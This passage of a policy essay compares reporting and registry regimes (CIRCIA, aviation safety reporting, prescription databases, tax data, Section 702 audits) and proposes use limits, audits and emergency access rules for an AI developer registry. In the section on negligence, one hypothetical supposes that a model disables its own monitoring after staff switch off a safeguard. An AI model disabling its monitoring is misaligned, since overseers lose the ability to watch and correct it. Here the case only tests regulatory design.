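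Federal, state, local and tribal governments may not regulate a company, including through enforcement actions, using information they obtained "solely" through its report to CISA. Regulators may still use the reports when they write general cybersecurity rules.

The bar also doesn't protect a company from a regulator that accepts reports to CISA in place of reports to itself. The Transportation Security Administration already requires the companies it regulates to report cyber incidents to CISA, so it could use those reports for enforcement. Companies that want a single report to satisfy every regulator would therefore lose this protection if regulators agreed. The loss would be small, because each regulator could otherwise demand its own report.

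Section 681e also bars lawsuits against a company for filing a report. No state or federal court or regulator may admit the report as evidence or make the company produce it. The same protections cover drafts and emails written solely to prepare it. The wording covers any trial, so prosecutors apparently couldn't show the report to a jury even when trying the hacker.

Finally, the public can't obtain the reports. The exemption avoids the drafting error in the FRONTIER bill's version. It also overrides state and local public-records laws, a protection New York can't offer AI developers, so a copy that reached a state agency would remain exempt.

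The bar covers only information obtained "solely" through reports to CISA, which limits how much it protects an AI developer. The proposed rule would cover most large information technology companies, so if thieves stole a model's weights and used the model to injure someone, the developer would probably have to report to both CISA and California. California's attorney general couldn't use the CISA report to bring an enforcement action, but could use the report filed with the state. CISA also interprets the law to mean that the bar doesn't protect reports other agencies collect under their own powers, even if those agencies later share them with CISA.

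### What a company loses by waiting for a subpoena

If CISA has reason to believe a company failed to report an incident, it first asks the company for information. Answers at this stage get the same protection as a report. If the company hasn't answered adequately after 72 hours, CISA's director can issue a subpoena. Under section 681d of the U.S. Code, the director may share the subpoenaed information with the attorney general or a federal regulator, who may use it for a prosecution or an enforcement action.

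CISA's (2024) proposed rule would remove the other protections from subpoenaed information too, including the bar on using it as evidence. CISA hopes that the threat of losing these protections will push companies to report on time. Enforcement depends heavily on this threat because section 681d sets no fine for failing to report, though a court can punish a company that defies the subpoena, and the government can stop giving that company contracts.

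This design is smart because the shield rewards cooperation. New York's law, by contrast, treats a developer the same whether it reports promptly or only after the state finds out, apart from the penalty for reporting late.

### Does protection produce fuller reports?

Nobody has had to file a report under CIRCIA yet, so it provides no evidence on whether shielding reports encourages people to file them. The aviation system allows a before-and-after comparison. Few people reported to the FAA in 1975, but they did report to NASA once it took over. The comparison is loose because the FAA also adjusted the terms to win over the main organizations of pilots and controllers, which then recommended the system to their members. We therefore can't separate the effect of the waiver from the effects of anonymity, trust in NASA and the organizations' support.

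ACSF (2026) argues that crews disclose their own errors more fully because its scheme doesn't tie reports to enforcement. It has seen many such reports but offers no comparison with a scheme that punishes people. It seems very likely that protection gets individuals to report more. The strongest support is still that aviation workers have voluntarily sent NASA 2.3 million reports, many admitting mistakes.

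A shield probably affects companies less than pilots. A pilot's identity is removed from the file after they report a mistake, but CISA needs to know which company is reporting, and the company's lawyers will read the report before it goes out. They know that customers can still sue over the incident, and they may worry that anything in the report will help someone find the evidence elsewhere. A shield would still remove one reason to write as little as possible.

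### Do shields hide negligence?

Under the original terms of the FAA's incident-reporting program, one timely report protected everyone involved in the incident from discipline, including people who hadn't filed. In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, called this "blanket immunity" and proposed to abolish it because the agency believed the waiver kept it from enforcing its rules properly. The label was a little unfair, since the waiver never covered accidents or crimes, and the FAA could still punish reckless flying that it learned about independently. Bond compromised after pilots' groups protested. Today the waiver protects only people who file a report themselves.

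The usual reply is that a shield protects the report, not the conduct it describes. CISA reads section 681e this way. A company that broke a state consumer-protection law can still be sued over the breach that followed. A court can order the company to produce the findings of experts it hired to investigate, even if it copied them into its report. Police can't attach the report to a warrant application but can use the facts in it.

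The argument that a shielded report still leaves room for enforcement is convincing when someone other than the reporter can discover the facts. Air traffic controllers, for example, can see that an aircraft is at the wrong altitude. The facts of the Hugging Face break-in were public, so a shield on OpenAI's report wouldn't have stopped California from suing.

The reply is much weaker for an incident that only the company knows about. Suppose a developer's staff negligently switch off a safeguard on a model that only they use, and the model then disables its monitoring. A regulator that learned of this only from a shielded report couldn't bring a case based on the report. It might not even be able to open an investigation, because a court could treat that as using the report to regulate.

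CIRCIA makes this problem worse by setting no conditions on the company's conduct. A company that ignored warnings for years gets the same protection for its tenth breach as a careful company gets for its first. The FAA's waiver excludes deliberate violations and people with recent violations. An AI law could copy those exclusions by waiving penalties for a developer that reports promptly, unless the developer had deliberately dropped a safeguard or broken the law in the last few years. The regulator could then read the report, investigate and order repairs, and the developer would still have a reason to be candid.

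### Who the shields protect

Aviation protects the people described in a report fairly well. If a first officer reports a captain's error, NASA deletes both names. But the captain gets no waiver without also filing a report, and both names go to the authorities if the report describes a crime or an accident.

CIRCIA's legal protections are mainly for the company. The bar on regulatory use covers only the company that had the incident or paid the ransom. CISA's proposed form would include the attacker's identity, if known, which federal investigators could use in a criminal case. Section 681e doesn't require anyone to notify an employee whom the company has wrongly named. An AI law with the same wording would protect a developer that reported a user for misusing its model, but not the user.

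The law requires some care with personal information. CISA would tell companies to report that hackers took medical records, for example, without including the records. It would delete personal information that wasn't directly related to a threat, except contact details, but could keep other details such as the usernames of hacked accounts. CISA decided against requiring companies to remove irrelevant personal information before filing, because that would make the deadlines harder to meet.

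Under the proposed rule, these privacy procedures wouldn't apply to anything CISA obtained by subpoena, leaving it covered mainly by the Privacy Act and other general federal rules. If a company refused to cooperate, its employees and customers would also lose protection, although they had no say in the decision.

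## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the main registries and reporting systems. Its last column shows whether officials used the records for a second purpose and how that happened.

| System | Who reports | Who is on record | Declared purpose | Who holds the records | Access limit | Use limit | Second use, and how it arose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, California and Illinois AI laws | Frontier developers | Developers, some owners, anyone a report names | Warning officials of risks to public safety | State offices | Need-to-know rule for internal-use reports in New York and California | None in New York or California | None known; most duties start in 2027 or 2028 |
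| FRONTIER bill (US, proposed) | Frontier developers | Developers, owners, anyone a report names | Overseeing risks from frontier models | Commerce Department | "Specific need to know" | None | Not in force |
| EU AI database | Providers of high-risk systems; public bodies that use them | Companies, public bodies, their contacts | Market surveillance and public accountability | European Commission | Mostly public; regulators only for police and migration systems | Purpose limitation, for personal data | None known; few entries before December 2027 |
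| China's AI filings | Providers of public-facing services | Companies | Controlling content and regulating the industry | Internet regulator | Officials only, apart from a public list | Confidentiality, with room for lawful transfers | Filing became approval before launch, through practice |
| US prescription databases | Pharmacies | Patients and prescribers | Drug enforcement, later also patient care | State agencies | From no police access to only a password | Rare | Risk scores, through new software; federal access despite state warrant rules, through subpoenas |
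| Suspicious activity reports | Banks | Customers | Criminal, tax, regulatory and intelligence work | US Treasury | Authorized staff at 464 agencies, no warrant | Very broad list of purposes | Little, because the purposes are so broad |
| CyberTipline | Online platforms | Users | Finding child sexual abuse | Nonprofit that a court treated as governmental | Mainly law enforcement | Police may disclose reports only for listed purposes | None known |
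| US tax returns | Taxpayers | Taxpayers and their families | Collecting tax | IRS | Judge's order or detailed written request | Only the case named in the request | Addresses for immigration enforcement, through a new reading of an exception |
| Eurodac | Asylum and border officials | Asylum seekers and irregular migrants | At first, allocating asylum claims | Central EU system | Serious crime, specific case, check by a verifying authority | At first, asylum claims only | Police searches, through an amendment |
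| TraceTogether | Residents' phones and tokens | Residents and their contacts | Contact tracing | Users' devices, then the government | At first, only an assurance | Seven categories of serious crime, by a later law | Murder investigation, through an existing police power |
| German truck tolls | Toll equipment | Truck drivers and owners | Charging tolls | Toll operator | Ban on transfer or seizure | Tolls only | None known since the 2004 ban |
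| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Pilots and other aviation workers | Reporters and their colleagues | Preventing accidents | NASA | NASA removes the names | No enforcement, except over crimes and accidents | None known |
| Cyber incident reports (CIRCIA) | Operators of critical infrastructure | Companies, sometimes suspects | Cybersecurity | Federal cyber agency | Federal agencies, for listed purposes | No use as evidence; no regulatory enforcement based solely on a report | Not in force |

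The table can be used to test explanations of why some limits held and others didn't. The systems are not a random sample, and several are well known because someone broke an assurance, so the table can't show how often registries acquire secondary uses.

### Four explanations

Prescription databases are the strongest evidence against the first possible explanation, that the most sensitive records get the best protection. A prescription can reveal an addiction or an anxiety disorder, yet 24 states let police read the records without a warrant or subpoena. Germany, by contrast, bars police from all access to records of truck positions on its motorways.

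Courts also disagree about what is sensitive. In *United States Department of Justice v. Michelle Ricco Jonas* (2022), the New Hampshire prescription case, the First Circuit reasoned that prescription records reveal at most a patient's diagnosis or several possible ones, which makes them more like bank records than phone location data. It also noted that pharmacies must keep essentially the same information open to inspection without a warrant. New Hampshire's legislature required a court order for the database but let officers inspect a pharmacy's records without one, which undermined the protection for the state's copy.

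The legal form of a limit better explains whether it held. The minister's assurance about TraceTogether and the IRS manual's rule against address-only requests both gave way easily, while the detailed conditions in the tax code gave judges grounds to stop a mass transfer. Agreements between agencies are weaker than they look. In February 2026 a federal appeals panel called the agreement between the IRS and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) "a nonbinding policy statement without legal effect", according to FedScoop's *Appeals court gives OK to IRS to keep sharing information*. On that view, people can't challenge such an agreement under the ordinary law on agency decisions. A Massachusetts judge had blocked the same agreement earlier that month, so the question isn't settled. A registry office that wants to impose conditions on recipients would still do better to put them in a regulation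 than in an agreement.

The verb a statute uses also matters. Under the tax code, the IRS "shall disclose" certain information after a valid request, and the government argues that this makes sharing addresses mandatory, according to Thomson Reuters' *Gov Urges 1st Circuit to Lift Block on IRS ICE Data Sharing*. New York's AI law says only that the office "may" transmit reports.

Eurodac counts most against legal form. Its original limit was binding and clear, and EU legislators amended it. Better drafting would not have helped.

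An independent keeper should find it easier to refuse improper requests. NASA has no power over pilots' licenses and no reason to want their names. At the IRS, by contrast, Treasury officials found a different official to approve ICE's request. But the New Hampshire case is strong evidence against relying on independence. The state's prescription program didn't answer to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), and the state fought the agency's subpoena for three and a half years and lost. When the state's attorney general objected that the subpoena law covers a "person" and not a state, the DEA served a new subpoena that named the program's manager. The First Circuit held that this was not a suit against the state and noted that only the manager could be held in contempt for refusing. NASA's best protection against a similar demand is that it has already returned the strip with the pilot's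 name.

An agency's power seems to explain which limits come under pressure better than which ones fail. The DEA won in Oregon, Utah and New Hampshire, which fits the more cynical explanation that powerful agencies get what they want. Germany's toll records are the strongest evidence against that explanation, because two interior ministers and the head of the federal police all wanted access to them and failed to get it. ICE had the Treasury's help, but it received fewer than 4 percent of the addresses it asked for before the courts stepped in.

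The limits that held tended either to bind the agency that wanted access, in terms specific enough for a court to apply, or to leave the record keeper with nothing useful to hand over.

### Audits, penalties and deletion dates

The FBI's searches of foreign intelligence data are an unusually well-documented test of how well audits work. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, US agencies can intercept the messages of foreigners overseas without asking a judge to approve each target. They also pick up messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, and the FBI can search the data by an American's name. From 2016 to 2021, Justice Department reviewers found large numbers of improper searches. Many came from "batch jobs", in which one command searches for many terms.

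The FBI and Congress responded with several new rules:

- The software leaves Section 702 data out of a search unless the user chooses to include it.
- Users must write down the facts that justify a search about an American.
- A supervisor or lawyer must approve each of these searches first, and only a lawyer can approve a batch.
- Negligent mistakes bring escalating penalties, which can include losing access, and supervisors who approve improper searches can face penalties too.
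- A 2024 law required the Justice Department to audit every search about an American within 180 days, though this duty was due to lapse by April 2026.

The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) found a large improvement. In the year to April 2025, 127 of about 9,089 searches about Americans (1.4 percent) broke the rules. Only 68 failed the legal standard for a search, mostly because of typing errors or forgotten filters. The inspector general relied on the department's own legal judgments and had only a year of data.

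Several rules changed at about the same time, so it's hard to say which ones worked. The Department of Justice says that requiring lawyers to approve batch jobs "almost eliminated" errors with the legal standard. A registry should probably copy that rule first, since some of the worst searches of other databases were also batches, such as the search of 480 fire department employees in Utah and ICE's request for 1.28 million addresses.

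But auditors can check only what the software records as a search. In March 2026 the secret court that supervises Section 702 objected to filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the required approval, written reasons or records, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical account, points out that such searches escape both the audits and the annual count. Eight days after the ruling, a government fact sheet still put the FBI's compliance at 98.9 percent. The ruling was unpublished in late October, so outsiders can't tell how many searches the audits missed. A registry law could prevent this by defining a search as any step that shows an official a record.

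The auditors also need staff and some independence from the people they check. The FBI's internal audit office had more than a dozen vacancies throughout its existence, and in 2025 the bureau moved to merge it into another division.

A hospital trial suggests that quick feedback reduces individual snooping. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports on 444 employees of a large medical center whom monitoring software had caught opening patients' records without a work reason. About half got an email on the night of the access, saying that the software had identified them and that such access violates privacy. Over the seven-month study, 2 percent of those who got the email did it again, compared with 40 percent of the rest. The hospital punished nobody until the trial ended.

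The effect is very large, but one of the researchers works for a company that sells such monitoring software. The paper also calls the trial nonrandomized, although it says the hospital chose the recipients at random. Nearly all the repeat offenses involved the same patient as the first offense, so these employees were probably curious about someone they knew. An email would do less to stop an official who believes a broad search is lawful, as the officer in Utah apparently did. The software could also check whether an employee was treating the patient. A registry would need an equivalent check, such as requiring an incident number for every search.

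Penalties work best if they cover carelessness as well as bad intent. The tax code's criminal penalties apply to willful disclosure, so an official who follows an approved procedure can say that any violation was accidental. The FBI's penalties also cover negligence. A survey at one Taiwanese medical center, *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, found that the certainty of punishment had less effect on employees' intention to comply if they thought the hospital was monitoring them closely. This is weak evidence because the survey measured intentions at a single hospital, but it suggests that monitoring may partly substitute for punishment.

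Deletion dates limit what later readers can obtain only if they are short. New Hampshire deletes prescription records after three years. The DEA's subpoena of June 2018 asked for records going back to February 2016, so all of them still existed. If the state had deleted records after one year, it would have had none for more than half of that period. The pharmacies would still have had the records, because federal law requires pharmacies to keep them for at least two years. Deletion also has to happen on schedule, since an office can't lawfully destroy records after it receives a subpoena for them.

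### A hacking model with 200 customers

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is very good at breaking into computer systems. It gives access to 200 vetted organizations, such as banks, hospitals and power companies, so that they can find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers exploit them. If each organization lets 50 employees use the model, 10,000 people have access. A registry could hold five kinds of information about this arrangement.

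Officials need the developer's identity so they know whom to call if someone steals the model. The likely second users are tax or foreign-investment investigators interested in the company's owners. The closest precedent is New York's disclosure statement, which also covers people who have sold their stakes. The registry doesn't need former owners' names for safety, so it shouldn't collect them. It can publish the company's name and delete old contacts at each renewal.

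**The model and its deployment.** This entry would describe what the model can do, how the developer protects its weights, and how many organizations can use it. Officials need this to judge how much harm a theft could do, but export-control officials could also use it to justify blocking the model's release. The closest precedent is China's filings, which officials turned from a notice into an approval. A limit on secondary use would suit this entry, like the EU's rule that officials may use documents from the AI Office's investigations only to enforce the AI Act. The registry should also log and audit access, since a description of the developer's security would help a thief.

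**Incidents.** Suppose somebody uses an employee's account at one of the 200 organizations to break into a hospital. A prompt report lets officials help the hospital and warn the other customers. The attorney general would want the same report as evidence that the developer had vetted its customers carelessly. CIRCIA is the closest precedent, so the limit should bar using the report as evidence against the developer, with an exception for deliberate violations, as in aviation. But CIRCIA does little to protect individuals, and the employee may be innocent if someone stole their password. The developer could identify the employee only by a code in the report and keep the name itself, which police could get with a warrant.

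The registry might want the names of the 200 customers so that it could warn them all after a theft. But a foreign spy who obtained the list would learn which organizations have a powerful hacking tool and may have weaknesses they haven't repaired. The likely second user inside government is an investigator on a case unrelated to AI safety who wants to know which companies hold the tool. The closest precedent is the prescription database, which also lists people whom nobody suspects.

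The office could do most of its work with the developer's vetting rules and the number of customers in each industry and country. The developer could keep the customers' names, warn them itself and let the office's inspectors read the list on its premises. European police and immigration authorities that build their own systems already keep the technical documents on their premises in this way. The warrant rule for police would also have to cover the developer's list. Otherwise a court could follow the First Circuit's reasoning about pharmacies and hold that nobody can expect privacy in a list that officials may inspect.

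Records of users' activity would include detailed descriptions of security holes in banks and hospitals, typed in by the 10,000 employees. The records could reveal an insider preparing an attack, but the developer can look for that itself because it already runs the model's filters. Detectives would want the records to investigate unrelated crimes, and intelligence agencies might want the security holes. Suspicious activity reports are the closest precedent, and hundreds of agencies can search those. The registry should not collect these records. The developer could delete them after, say, 90 days unless they concern an incident, and send the registry only totals, as Canada's bill would require for referrals to the police.

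With these limits, the registry would hold the developer's contacts, a description of the model, some statistics and a few incident reports, but no list of the 200 customers or 10,000 users.

### Where a state's limits stop

If New York adopted all these limits, they would bind its AI office and the state's police, but they would not reliably stop a federal agency whose subpoena power covered the investigation. The Ninth Circuit ruled against Oregon on this point in *Or. Prescription Drug Monitoring Program v. DEA* (2017). New Hampshire did not contest on appeal that the federal subpoena law overrides a state's rule requiring a court order.

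The test for enforcing such a subpoena is also easy to meet. According to the First Circuit, a challenge to the agency's purpose fails unless the agency's claim of authority is "obviously apocryphal".

New York would have one argument left, that the word "person" in a federal statute doesn't include a state. Courts normally presume this, but the First Circuit set the presumption aside for drug subpoenas because of the statute's purpose and its history, which goes back to a 1955 law. Another agency's statute may have a different history, so New York could raise the argument again. But the ruling that a subpoena to an employee isn't a suit against the state would help any federal agency.

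A state could also negotiate. The Justice Department's inspector general urged the DEA to reach agreements with states on timely access that protects privacy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Medical Prescription Warrantless Searches Get New Challenge*. But an agency that can issue a subpoena whenever talks fail has little reason to accept strict terms.

The limits that would still work are the ones that leave the office with less to hand over, such as not collecting customers' names and deleting old reports on schedule. The agency could then go to the developer. Only Congress could close that route and the others, by passing a statute that does the following:

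- bars federal agencies from obtaining registry records under any other law, except with a warrant or in an emergency;
- applies the same rule to the customer lists and user records that developers keep;
- makes the use limit and the deletion date follow every copy, whichever agency or state holds it;
- exempts every copy from federal and state public-records laws.

CIRCIA already does part of this for cyber reports. The FRONTIER bill, as introduced, does none of the four things.

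### An exception for emergencies

Some strict limits could slow the response to an attack. If criminals stole the login of one of the 200 organizations and used the model to shut down hospitals, officials would need the names of the other organizations that night, in case the criminals had their logins too. Only the warrant rule and the choice to leave the names with the developer could delay them, because a bar on use as evidence, a deletion date and an audit all take effect after officials have read the record. The developer could send the names within minutes if it kept someone on call, and a law could require that. New York's 24-hour warnings already go straight to the police or another suitable authority.

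Limits can also slow officials by making them reluctant to search. FBI searches of Section 702 data declined for several years, then fell further after the 2024 law. Several witnesses told the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General that they were very worried the FBI might miss critical threats. The inspector general didn't study why searches fell, and part of the drop may be due to the end of improper searches. Still, an AI registry would be of little use in an attack if its staff were afraid to search it.

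The 2024 law has an emergency exception, but the FBI's version of it is slow. The law bans searches of Section 702 data solely for evidence of a crime, except in a few situations, such as when a search could help to reduce a threat to life. FBI policy requires a lawyer's approval even then, and technical staff have to run the search for the agent. Eurodac's rule is a better model, because it lets the verifying authority check an urgent search afterwards. For an AI registry, an exception could work like this:

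1. A designated duty officer may open a record without a warrant, or demand one from the developer, if the officer reasonably believes that someone faces death or serious injury and that waiting would add to the danger.
2. The officer first types a sentence or two describing the danger. The software logs the officer's name, the time and the record.
3. The officer may share only what others need to stop the danger, and they may not use it for anything else.
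4. Within 72 hours the office sends the log to a judge under seal.
5. If the judge finds that there was no emergency, everyone who received the record must delete it, and nobody may use it as evidence. The office tells the person on record, and the officer faces the same escalating penalties as for any other improper search.

Courts can already handle sealed notices of this kind. The order restricting the IRS requires it to notify the court before sending ICE more addresses, and allows the notice to be sealed to protect investigations. The government called the order "highly unusual and harmful", but the appeals court found that the notice requirement reasonably balances the two sides' interests, according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data* (2026). Advance notice protects people better than a later review, because a judge can't undo a disclosure. A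 later review is justified only when the need is truly urgent.

Officials may also stretch the meaning of "emergency". The office should therefore publish each year how often officers used the exception and how often the judge rejected their reasons. Officers should need the exception only a few times a year for a registry of a few companies, so if they used it hundreds of times, legislators would know they were using it to avoid getting warrants.
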